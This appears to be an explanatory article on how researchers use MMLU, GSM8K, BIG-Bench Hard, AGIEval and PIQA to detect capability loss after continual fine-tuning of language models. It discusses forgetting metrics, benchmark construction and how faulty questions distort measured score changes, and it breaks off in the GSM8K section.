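# MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and PIQA as tests of what a language model loses after continual adaptation

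## What the check is for and how it is run

Developers usually keep training a large language model after the first version works. Suppose a company trains a general chat model on contracts and court rulings, then on clinical notes, then on program code. After each round, the company tests the model on the subject just covered, and the scores go up. But it hasn't trained or tested the model on school arithmetic during this time, and wants to know whether the model can still do it. The usual way to find out is to run the model on public tests that have little to do with the new material, before and after the training, and compare the scores. MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and PIQA are among the tests that researchers use most often for this.

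### Training a model again

A language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which a training program feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next piece of text well. Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights using a much smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with good responses (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Models*). Developers can also resume pre-training on new raw text, such as a corpus of case law, which is called continual pre-training.

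Retraining a model from scratch on old and new data together would avoid many difficulties, but Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this prohibitively expensive in their survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*. Developers therefore keep updating the model they have, a practice called continual adaptation. Its most common form is sequential fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on one task after another. The ordered series of tasks is the adaptation stream, and the model before the stream begins is the starting model.

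New training can damage old abilities. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, without accounting for how the same weights support other abilities, such as arithmetic. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trace the problem to ordinary training's assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A stream of training data breaks this assumption when, for example, all the legal examples come before the medical ones. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, even when the loss is small.

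A model that learns nothing new also forgets nothing, so a report of zero forgetting means little without the score on the new task beside it. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, illustrate this with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of zero the model neither learns nor forgets, while at a high rate it may learn the new task but change enough to lose old ones. Because a method can look good at retention by teaching very little, they chose training tasks on which their starting models had room to improve. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning*, use the customary terms "plasticity" for learning new tasks quickly and "stability" for retaining old ones.

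Much of the research on forgetting uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has nearly 17 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains two matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with about 131,000 numbers in total. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix and is added to it when the model runs. The model can still forget, because it uses these additions to answer every question. Removing them restores the original model but also removes what it learned from the new task.

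In replay, developers mix earlier or general examples into the new training data, so that each round also rehearses some of what came before. *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for instance, replayed 10% of the historical data. Under a fixed training budget, every replayed example takes the place of a new one, a trade-off that *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to manage automatically. A company that adapts a model is often not the one that pre-trained it, and may have no access to the original data. When *Replay on Demand* adapted models of the Qwen3.5 family, whose pre-training data are not public, it replayed data from another family, Nemotron, as a substitute.

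### Two kinds of forgetting

In the example, the legal skill that the company taught the model in the first round may fade during the rounds on medicine and code. Arithmetic and other abilities that the model had from the start may also fade, though they never appeared in the stream. Shi and colleagues call the loss of earlier tasks "horizontal" forgetting and the loss of general knowledge "vertical" forgetting.

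For earlier tasks in the stream the standard measure is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined. After each round the researcher tests the model on the tasks of the stream and writes the scores in a grid, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks in all,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer is the average change in a model's score on each task except the last, measured from just after it learned the task to the end of the stream. Suppose a model is trained on law, then medicine, then coding. If its law score falls from 70 after the legal round to 58 at the end, and its medicine score falls from 66 after the medical round to 62 at the end, the differences are −12 and −4, and backward transfer is −8. Coding is excluded because no training followed it. A positive value means that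 later training improved earlier skills, which does happen.

Published figures depend on the formula each paper uses. In *TRACE*, Wang and colleagues divide by the number of tasks so far, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide by one fewer. Using the *TRACE* divisor would change the −8 in the example to −5.3. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (2026) also divides by the full number of tasks but flips the sign, so the same model would show a "forgetting" of +5.3.

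None of these versions can detect a loss of arithmetic, because the grid has columns only for tasks in the stream. There is also no score from just after the model learned arithmetic to compare against, because it learned arithmetic during pre-training, long before the company acquired it. The check must therefore use a test from outside the stream and compare the adapted model's score with the starting model's. Such a test is called a held-out benchmark, which means only that it is not part of the adaptation stream. The model may well have seen the questions in earlier training. General capability is the broad set of abilities the model had before adaptation, but in practice the check covers only the abilities that the chosen benchmarks sample.

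A more direct way to look for general losses is to measure how well the adapted model still predicts the kind of text it first trained on. Thede and colleagues did this for Nemotron models alongside their benchmark tests, using samples of Nemotron's own pre-training data. Most people who adapt a model have no such samples, and a rise in prediction error would not show them which abilities had suffered.

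### Before and after

Researchers first choose the tests, the wording of the prompts, the number of solved examples to show before each question, and the rule for marking an output right or wrong, all of which must then stay fixed. They usually use a shared program for this. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, ran every model through the EleutherAI LM Evaluation Harness, a free tool that supplies standard prompts and scoring for many benchmarks, so that the scores would be directly comparable. The starting model is tested first. Copying its scores from the developer's launch report is unreliable, because a different prompt or scoring rule can change a score even when the model is the same.

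Researchers run the same tests again after adaptation, and some run them at every stage. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) scored the starting model and each successive version as it went through five tasks, and Joshi and colleagues ran their general suite at the end of each phase of a two-task stream. Others test only the final model, as *GeRe* (2025) does after a stream of 15 tasks. Testing only at the end takes less compute and gives the total loss. Testing at every stage also shows when the loss happened, but not fully why. Luo and colleagues used a single order of tasks, so a drop after the third task could come from its content or from its position in the sequence.

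The comparison is the adapted model's score minus the starting model's. Joshi and colleagues compute this difference for both the new task and the average of the general suite, and interpret the two together.

Keeping a test outside the stream of new tasks takes some care. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, so they counted the mathematics part of AGIEval as a test of the new skill and checked for forgetting on MMLU and AGIEval with mathematics left out. In one of the experiments that Joshi and colleagues reran, MMLU was the new task, so forgetting had to be measured on other tests. MMLU also contains questions on anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, so it is only partly an outside test for the company in the example. The medical round could raise one part of the score while another part falls.

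The tests can also leak into training if developers consult them while choosing training settings. Atreya and colleagues state that no method in their comparison optimised for the general benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues did choose settings with retention in mind, so they split each general benchmark into one portion for choosing settings and another for the final report.

### What the five tests sample

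- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic in the form of short word problems.
- BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH: 23 difficult reasoning tasks from a larger collection called BIG-bench.
- AGIEval: questions from exams written for people, such as college entrance and law school admission tests.
- PIQA: everyday physical common sense, as a choice between two ways of doing something.

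Researchers use these benchmarks together partly because adaptation does not weaken all abilities equally. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which covers models fine-tuned with LoRA on data about human behaviour, the smallest model lost 25 percentage points on GSM8K but only two on PIQA, so PIQA alone would have shown almost no loss.

The other reasons are practical. All five tests are public, and a program can mark them without human graders, so running them takes few resources compared with training. Developers also routinely report results on many of them, so newcomers can check their set-up against published scores. The standard suite for OLMo, a family of openly documented models, has ten tests, among them MMLU, GSM8K and the English part of AGIEval. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained its own version of a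 one-billion-parameter OLMo model and could compare it directly with the published one. The scores were close: 44.3 against 44.3 on MMLU, 44.0 against 43.8 on GSM8K, and 34.8 against 36.3 on AGIEval.

Building a better test from scratch is less attractive than reusing existing ones. For *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) wanted a much wider check, including tool use and willingness to answer, but they still assembled it from 28 existing benchmarks. They argued that a new benchmark would take great effort across several disciplines and that benchmarks now go out of date quickly.

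### The practice since 2023

Earlier work on streams of language tasks mostly tested whether a model still did well on those tasks. Luo and colleagues tested whether it kept its general knowledge, and said they were the first to do so for text-generating models under this kind of training. Their stream was made up of writing tasks (simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining, composing headlines), and their general tests included MMLU and PIQA but neither GSM8K nor BIG-Bench Hard. Within months *TRACE* had added both, and reported that a Llama 2 chat model fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K. In 2024 Ren and colleagues ran a stream much like the company's, which included clinical, legal and financial tasks.

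Other papers apply the check to continual pre-training. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) uses AGIEval and BIG-bench, the parent collection of BIG-Bench Hard. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), on teaching a model from a limited amount of text, includes MMLU and GSM8K in its general tests. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), on clinical models, includes GSM8K and a professionally translated MMLU. The check is common but not universal. In 2024, Shi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of domain-specific pre-training and found that 13 overlooked possible side effects on general knowledge.

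Thirteen works from these years used the five tests as follows.

| Work | Adapted on | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | AGIEval | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2023 | five writing tasks | yes | | | | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, *TRACE*, 2023 | eight mixed tasks | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| Ren and colleagues, 2024 | eight mixed tasks | yes | | yes | | yes |
| *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct*, 2024 | domain text | | | BIG-bench | yes | |
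| *Knowledge-Instruct*, 2025 | limited new text | yes | yes | | | |
| *GeRe*, 2025 | 15 tasks | yes | | | | |
| Thede and colleagues, *CapTrack*, 2026 | legal or medical data | variants | yes | | | |
| *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026 | human behaviour | yes | yes | | | yes |
| Atreya and colleagues, 2026 | newer Wikipedia text or code | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| Thede and colleagues, *Replay on Demand*, 2026 | legal or German text | selected subjects | | yes | | yes |
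| Wang and colleagues, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, 2026 | mathematics | yes | | | yes | |
| *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, 2026 | clinical text | translated | yes | | | |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2026 | science, tool use, law | yes | | | | |

No row of the table includes all five benchmarks. Some version of MMLU appears in every row but one, and AGIEval appears in two. The "variants" in *CapTrack* are a reworded MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor that also appears alongside the original MMLU in several of the other works.

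The set is a convention that grew as researchers borrowed from earlier papers. Nobody designed it by deciding which abilities a general check should cover and how much each should count. Wang and colleagues took their *TRACE* settings for MMLU and PIQA from the report on Meta's Llama 2 models, where Meta had used those tests to present a new model to the public. Three years later, Joshi and colleagues built their general suite by combining six kinds of test from one earlier paper with three from another.

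## Three tests of choosing an answer: MMLU, AGIEval and PIQA

In MMLU, PIQA and most of AGIEval, the model picks the correct answer to each question from two or more options, and a program checks its choice against an answer key. The score expected from random guessing, called the chance level, is 25% with four options and 50% with two. If a model scores close to chance before adaptation, its score has little room to fall, however much damage the adaptation does.

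### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), when models were reaching human scores on each new language test within about a year. Those tests mostly covered language skills or everyday knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how much a model had learned about school and university subjects from its pre-training text, so they supplied no large set of practice questions.

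Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which is used in US graduate admissions. Many of the 57 subjects have a level in the name. High School Psychology resembles the American Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. The subjects fall into four groups: the humanities (including law), the social sciences, science and mathematics, and a final group covering medicine, business and facts about the world.

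The collection has 15,908 questions, each with four options. Five per subject serve as solved examples, 1,540 form a validation set for choosing settings, and the other 14,000 or so form the test set, on which researchers report scores. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

The subjects test different abilities. One Anatomy question is about the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, a small bone in the neck, and a model must either recall this or guess. A High School Mathematics question is about how many times three lights, which blink every two, three and five seconds, all come on together during a seven-minute dance, counting the beginning and the end. This takes calculation rather than recall of a single fact. The lights coincide every 30 seconds, which gives 14 times after the start, so the answer is 15.

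The usual MMLU prompt still follows the original paper. It opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, continues with up to five solved examples, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer (probability scoring).

People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5% on MMLU, less than ten points above chance. The often-quoted expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of human candidates on the exams the questions came from, and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. The largest model they tested, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, scored 43.9% with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without. Its three smaller versions scored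 about 25%, which is chance, so MMLU could not have detected any forgetting in them.

GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely by subject. It scored 47.4% on College Medicine but 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics, and nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. It could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but still complete "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that models learn facts from text more readily than they learn procedures. A single MMLU score therefore combines factual and procedural knowledge, which a model can learn separately and may lose separately.

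A researcher can combine MMLU's 57 subject scores by counting every question equally or by averaging the subject scores, so that every subject counts equally. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of each subject in the copy of MMLU that the EleutherAI harness uses, which has 14,042 test questions. Professional Law has 1,534 questions and makes up 10.9% of the score when questions count equally and 1.8% when subjects do. Ten subjects, including College Chemistry and Medical Genetics, have only 100 questions each. Together they make up 7.1% of the score when questions count equally and 17.5% when subjects do.

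This can change whether a model appears to have forgotten anything. Suppose the company's model gains 20 points on Professional Law from its legal round, loses 10 points on each of the ten smallest subjects, and stays level elsewhere. Its MMLU score rises by 1.5 points if every question counts equally, but falls by 1.4 if every subject does. Both figures are correct, and readers can't tell which one a paper reports unless it states its method.

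(A gain of 20 points in the matching subject is generous. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to improve an older model, RoBERTa, on Professional Law. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions brought it to 32.8%, and pre-training it further on some 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before the fine-tuning raised that only to 36.1%.)

Researchers who study forgetting also split up MMLU, but in different ways. In their mathematics study, Wang and colleagues left out subjects such as abstract algebra, college mathematics and high school statistics. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also includes formal logic and econometrics in its mathematics group. Its "science and tech" group has 24 subjects, including marketing, accounting and nutrition. Two papers could therefore both report that a model kept its science knowledge but base this on quite different sets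 of questions.

### Faulty questions in MMLU

Some MMLU questions are flawed. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions in every subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked for each question's original source, then judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option.

They found 338 faulty questions, or 5.9% of the sample. Weighting each subject by its size gives the paper's figure for all of MMLU, 6.49%, or about 910 questions. Unclear questions account for 2.47 points of that, questions with several right answers for 1.54, wrong answer keys for 1.42, questions with no right answer for 0.62, and unclear options for 0.44.

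The faults are concentrated in some subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, including 33 with a wrong answer key, while nine subjects had no faults at all. Some College Chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and the conversion turned the end of the question into option A and dropped option D. An Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. Professional Law covers American law but doesn't specify the country or which state's rules apply. Only 18 of its 100 sampled questions were faulty, but the subject is so large that it probably contains about 30% of all the faulty questions in MMLU.

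Some of these judgements are debatable. Gema and colleagues had three annotators label the same questions in five of the worst subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.64 in Human Sexuality to 0.96 in Formal Logic.

The audit produced MMLU-Redux, an annotated version of part of MMLU. It keeps the original wording and answer key of all 5,700 questions, labels each with its type of error, if any, and gives a suggested answer for some. Researchers who want a clean test can filter out the faulty questions, which leaves 5,362. The other 8,342 questions in the MMLU test set have not been checked this way. Because MMLU-Redux takes 100 questions from every subject, the two ways of averaging give the same overall score until faulty questions are removed.

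Removing faulty questions can change scores a great deal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the Virology questions and 93% on the sound ones, which moved it from 16th place among the models to joint first. But not every shift in the paper can be due to the faults. Gema and colleagues also report that GPT-4 dropped from 91% to 43% on Human Sexuality when they kept only the sound questions. A model that scores 91% on the subject's 131 questions gets only about 12 wrong. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound questions, it would still score about 86% on those. The 43% probably reflects some other difference between the two sets of results.

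In a check for forgetting, the same model takes the same faulty questions twice, and it might seem that the faults cancel out. They mostly do, but not entirely. Let $e$ be the share of faulty questions, $a$ the model's accuracy on sound ones, and $b$ the rate at which its choice happens to match the key on faulty ones. The score $S$ and its change after adaptation are

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,b, \qquad \Delta S = (1-e)\,\Delta a + e\,\Delta b$$

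If the model matches the key on faulty questions as often as before, $\Delta b$ is zero and the measured change is the true change multiplied by $1-e$. When 6.49% of questions are faulty, a true fall of 10 points is measured as 9.4, a negligible difference. In Virology, where 57% are faulty, the same fall is measured as 4.3.

But $b$ can also change. Gema and colleagues noticed that in Professional Law and Formal Logic some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and took this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the key during pre-training. Suppose a starting model matches the key on 60% of faulty questions because it has seen them, and adaptation makes it forget those answers, so that it matches on only 25%. Its MMLU score then falls by 2.3 points without any loss of real knowledge.

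Faulty questions also add noise. If the model guesses on them, and guesses again independently after adaptation, the change in its score will typically be off by about 0.1 points on the whole test and 3.6 points on Virology. A researcher who singles out Virology because its score fell by four points may be seeing only this noise.

Finding the remaining errors automatically is hard. The best set-up that Gema and colleagues tried, in which Claude 3 Opus could consult retrieved reference text, scored only 41.9 out of 100 on a measure that rewards catching faults more than avoiding false alarms. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) disturbs each question with noise and flags those where the model's answer probabilities behave oddly. Judged against the expert labels in MMLU-Redux, this method found more faulty questions than random checking would, but it missed many.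 Newer tests can repeat old mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced answer-key errors that later benchmarks had copied from their sources without rechecking, including some from MMLU-Pro.

When a model's MMLU score falls, its subject scores give some indication of why. Lost facts should lower scores in subjects that depend on memory, such as Anatomy, and weaker reasoning should lower them in mathematics, physics and formal logic. The division is rough, since a hard medical question may need both. A similar fall in almost every subject looks less like the loss of particular knowledge, and may mean that the new training has disturbed how the model chooses a letter. A model that has spent its last thousand training steps writing clinical notes has had little practice at replying with just "B". Even small changes in format can lower the score. Hendrycks and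 colleagues found that UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, lost several percentage points when they left an end-of-text marker out of its input. A simple check is to count how often the model picks each letter before and after adaptation. If it used to spread its answers over all four letters and now favours A, it may still know the answers.

### AGIEval

MMLU's questions come from various websites and books, all in English. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) objected in *AGIEval* that it was unclear whether these sources were of professional quality. They built their own test at Microsoft from official exams, in English and Chinese, for university entrance, jobs and professional licences. The largest is the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, which about 12 million students take each year. The others include the American SAT, the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), graduate admission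 tests, American school mathematics competitions, and the Chinese civil service and lawyer qualification exams. Zhong and colleagues dropped essays and other questions that need a human marker.

AGIEval has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks, all of them for testing. Zhong and colleagues collected the 2,506 Gaokao and SAT questions from public web pages. The other 5,556 come from existing datasets. For example, the LSAT questions come from earlier collections of exams given between 1991 and 2016, and 1,000 competition problems come from the MATH dataset.

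Most AGIEval questions offer four or five options, so the chance level is 25% in some tasks and 20% in others. The MATH problems and 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao have no options, so the model has to write the answer itself and guessing almost never works. These 1,118 questions are 14% of the total, so AGIEval is not entirely multiple-choice.

One LSAT puzzle puts eight books on three shelves, with at least two books on each shelf and more on the bottom shelf than on the top. Candidates must work out what follows, for instance that the top shelf holds exactly two books, and they need no outside knowledge to do so. A Gaokao biology question, by contrast, asks candidates to find the false statement among four about the hypothalamus, a region of the brain. The false statement is that the hypothalamus secretes thyroid-stimulating hormone, which comes from the pituitary gland.

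Zhong and colleagues ran AGIEval four ways: with no solved examples or with five, and with or without a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working before answering. The choice affects scores considerably. Without examples, GPT-4's score on SAT mathematics rose from 64.6% to 95.0% when it wrote out its working, but its score on the Gaokao's Chinese paper fell from 53.3% to 44.7%. Its average over all tasks was 56.4% with neither examples nor working and 61.3% with both. ChatGPT, its predecessor, averaged 42.9% with neither.

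For comparison, Zhong and colleagues give 67% for an average candidate and 91% for a top one. These human figures are approximate, because for the SAT, LSAT and Gaokao they are exam marks rescaled to 100 rather than the share of questions answered correctly. All three LSAT sections have the same two human scores, 56 and 91.

Papers that report "AGIEval" have often run different parts of it. OLMo's developers use only the English part, and Wang and colleagues removed the mathematics. A laboratory whose software handles only multiple choice may leave out the questions that need written answers. The following table uses GPT-4's published results to show how much the choice of parts changes the score. All the scores come from the same run, with no solved examples and no written working. All except the published average are recalculated from the scores on the individual tasks.

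| What the average covers | Questions | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, each counting equally (the published average) | 8,062 | 56.4% |
| All tasks, each question counting equally | 8,062 | 51.2% |
| Chinese exams only | 4,731 | 54.4% |
| English exams only | 3,331 | 60.1% |
| English exams without the written-answer problems | 2,331 | 63.6% |
| All exams without the five mathematics tasks | 6,119 | 61.9% |

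The published average also includes the SAT's reading questions twice, once in the normal form and once with the reading passages removed.

A paper that uses the same part of AGIEval before and after adaptation can compare its own scores fairly, but drops reported by papers that use different parts may not be comparable. Suppose the company adapts its model on English contracts and the model's Chinese gets worse. A paper that runs only the English exams would report no loss on AGIEval, while a paper that runs all the exams would report a clear loss, because 59% of the questions come from the Chinese exams.

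Zhong and colleagues report no check of their answer keys and no error rate. Exam boards have good reason to vet their questions, so unclear wording might be rarer than in MMLU. But errors can still enter when exam papers are converted to data files, as happened in MMLU's College Chemistry, and AGIEval inherits any mistakes in the datasets it reuses. It also includes 651 logic questions in both the original Chinese and an English translation, and a translation can spoil a puzzle that depends on exact wording.

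Audits of other tests give some idea of the error rate to expect. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an audit of 15 Arabic sets of test questions. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%, with rates from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets. The auditors reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. This saves work but misses questions where every model has learned the same wrong answer as the key, so the true error rate may be higher. With an error rate of 5%, a true fall of 10 points on AGIEval would show up as about 9.5 points, and with 18%, as about 8.2. The shrinkage would differ from task to task.

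AGIEval's parts differ so much that comparing them can help explain a fall in score. The same logic questions appear in Chinese and English, so if the score drops only on the Chinese version, the model has probably lost some of its Chinese. A drop on both would suggest weaker reasoning. A drop on Gaokao history but not on the logic questions points to lost facts. The written-answer problems have no options, so a drop there cannot come from trouble choosing among them, although a model may also lose marks there if it has started to write its answers in a different form.

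GPT-4 scored 88.8% on the SAT English reading questions with the passages and 51.0% without them, about twice the chance level. It may have remembered some of the questions, or some wrong options may be recognizable without the passage. Either way, a model that lost all ability to use a long passage might still score around 50% on this task, and a researcher who expected a drop to 25% would underestimate the damage.

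Scores on some parts of AGIEval have little room to fall. On the LSAT's analytical puzzles, such as the bookshelf puzzle, ChatGPT scored 24.4% and GPT-4 35.2%, against a chance level of 20%. For a model that starts near these scores, a steady score on those puzzles after adaptation is not evidence that it kept its abilities.

Reading a model's answers takes more work than scoring them but can reveal more. Zhong and colleagues took 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers from each task and had experts judge whether the model had understood the question, recalled the right knowledge, reasoned correctly and calculated correctly. Its understanding was mostly good, and its reasoning was the weakest of the four. A researcher could do the same with questions a model got right before adaptation and wrong after it.

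### PIQA

PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) tests everyday physical knowledge, which people don't take exams in. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019, *PIQA*) were interested in this knowledge because people seldom write it down. For example, hardly any text mentions that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, because everyone knows it, so a model trained only on text may never learn it.

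Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two candidate solutions. In one, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the solutions are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with either a solid seal or a hair net and switch it on. Only the hair net lets air through and catches the object. In other questions both solutions might work, but one is plainly more sensible. For example, to keep the clocks in a house accurate, a person could buy digital clocks or have someone stand at a sundial and shout out the time.

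Paid online workers wrote PIQA's questions. At first the researchers asked them for tasks and tools, but the workers kept thinking of forks and hammers. So each worker got a link to a project on Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself instructions, for inspiration. The worker then wrote a goal, a solution that works, and a trick, meaning a similar solution that fails for a subtle reason. Other workers checked the results, and Bisk and colleagues removed questions on which the checkers disagreed. This also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as woodworking terms.

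Bisk and colleagues also removed superficial cues, using a filtering method called AFLite. Writers of wrong answers tend to leave traces, such as a favourite word or turn of phrase, and a model can learn to spot these without knowing anything about the objects in the question. Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned a model, BERT, on 5,000 of the questions and used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and threw out the questions whose answers these classifiers could predict too easily. In the questions that remain, the two solutions have very similar wording, and in about 60% of the questions they differ by only one or two words.

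PIQA has more than 16,000 training questions, about 2,000 for validation and about 3,000 for testing. Papers usually report scores on the validation set, because the public release leaves out the test answers. The only human score, 94.9%, also comes from the validation set. It is a majority vote among workers who had done well in a qualifying round, so an average person answering alone might score lower. If a developer has used the validation questions to tune a model's training, they are no longer an independent test of that model.

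The first PIQA results are not comparable with the scores in today's studies of forgetting, because Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the training questions before testing it. The best model, RoBERTa, reached 79.2% on the validation set and 77.1% on the test set. BERT, the model used in the filter, came last of the three with 66.8% on the test set, as one would expect if the filter had removed what BERT found easy. Researchers now usually run PIQA on models without this training. A common method presents the goal as a question and compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each solution, so the model doesn't have to answer with a letter.

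With only two options, half the scale is out of use. The gap between chance and the human score is 45 points on PIQA, compared with 65 between chance and the estimated expert score on MMLU. Guessing also hides part of any loss. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest among $n$ options. Its expected score is

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

When $k$ falls by 10 points, the score falls by 7.5 points if there are four options and by only 5 if there are two. A PIQA score of 80% corresponds to a $k$ of 60%. If $k$ then falls by a tenth, to 54%, the score drops only to 77%. Dividing answers into known and guessed is a simplification, but the direction of the effect is right. The small model fine-tuned on human behaviour lost two points on PIQA, which would be about four points of $k$. That is still far less than it lost on GSM8K, so the format of the test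 explains only a little of the difference.

Bisk and colleagues did find flaws in their own questions, though they don't say how many. Some of the models' apparent errors on the validation set turned out to be correct answers that a person would need a web search to confirm. The human score sets a rough limit on how many questions are flawed. A majority of qualified workers disagreed with the answer key on 5.1% of the questions, and in each case either the workers or the key was wrong.

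*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) sorts doubtful questions from similar tests by type. The most common problems were ambiguity, where the answer depends on an assumption that the question doesn't state, and a mismatch in meaning between the question and an option. PIQA's questions about which of two workable solutions is more sensible seem especially prone to ambiguity, since the better choice can depend on what a person has available. This is a guess, and an audit would be needed to estimate PIQA's error rate.

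A wrong answer key distorts the measured change in score more in a two-option test such as PIQA than in MMLU, which has four options. With two options, a model scores a point on a wrongly keyed question only when it makes a mistake, so it scores more points there as it gets worse. If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong and the model makes errors equally often on all questions, the measured change is $(1-2w)$ times the true change. With 5% of keys wrong, a true fall of 10 points would be measured as 9. On MMLU it would be measured as 9.3 to 9.5, because a model that misses the right answer often picks an option other than the one in the key.

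Studies of forgetting tend to use PIQA as one of several tests of common sense. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on mathematics and then tested them on PIQA and four other benchmarks. It left out WinoGrande and BoolQ because the models had improved on them, which it says reflects transfer from the new task and not forgetting. Leaving out these gains makes the average look worse, and a reader who wants to know how the models' common sense fared overall needs them as well. PIQA's inclusion shows only that its score had not improved.

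A fall on PIQA could mean that the model has lost practical knowledge about objects. It could also mean that the model reads less well, since in many questions the two solutions differ by a single word. RoBERTa, for instance, got 90% right when the solutions differed in the word "spoon", but did little better than chance when they differed in "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". If most of an adapted model's losses are on questions of the second kind, it may be handling relations between things less well while still knowing about the objects themselves.

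A lower score on PIQA is less likely than one on MMLU to come from a disturbance in how the model chooses between options, at least when researchers compare the probabilities of whole solutions. A model adapted to legal writing will assign most household advice a lower probability. But when two solutions share nearly all their words, the change in style lowers both probabilities by about the same amount, so their comparison changes little. This is less true for the minority of questions whose solutions are worded quite differently.

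## Two tests of working out an answer: GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard

MMLU and PIQA are multiple choice, so the model has to pick the right answer from a list. In GSM8K the model has to produce the answer itself, normally after several lines of arithmetic, and a guess almost never succeeds. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer options, but many also take several steps to solve. A model can retain facts and still get worse at carrying out steps in order, so its scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard can fall while its scores on MMLU and PIQA hold steady.

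### GSM8K

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) introduced GSM8K because models that did well on many other tasks still made disastrous mistakes in multi-step mathematics. GSM8K has about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. Each takes two to eight steps and needs little more than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

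Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote the rest. The writers could use questions generated by GPT-3, either as starting points or unchanged, so the problems are not purely human work. Cobbe and colleagues measured how similar the problems were to one another and gave the writers feedback to keep them from reusing the same template. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded any with differing answers.

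Here is a made-up problem of the same kind. A school buys 12 boxes of 30 notebooks. It gives 45 to the art room and shares the rest equally among nine classes. Each class sells a fifth of its notebooks at $2 each. How much money do the classes raise altogether?

1. The boxes hold 12 × 30 = 360 notebooks.
2. After the art room takes its share, 360 − 45 = 315 remain.
3. Each class gets 315 ÷ 9 = 35.
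4. Each class sells 35 ÷ 5 = 7.
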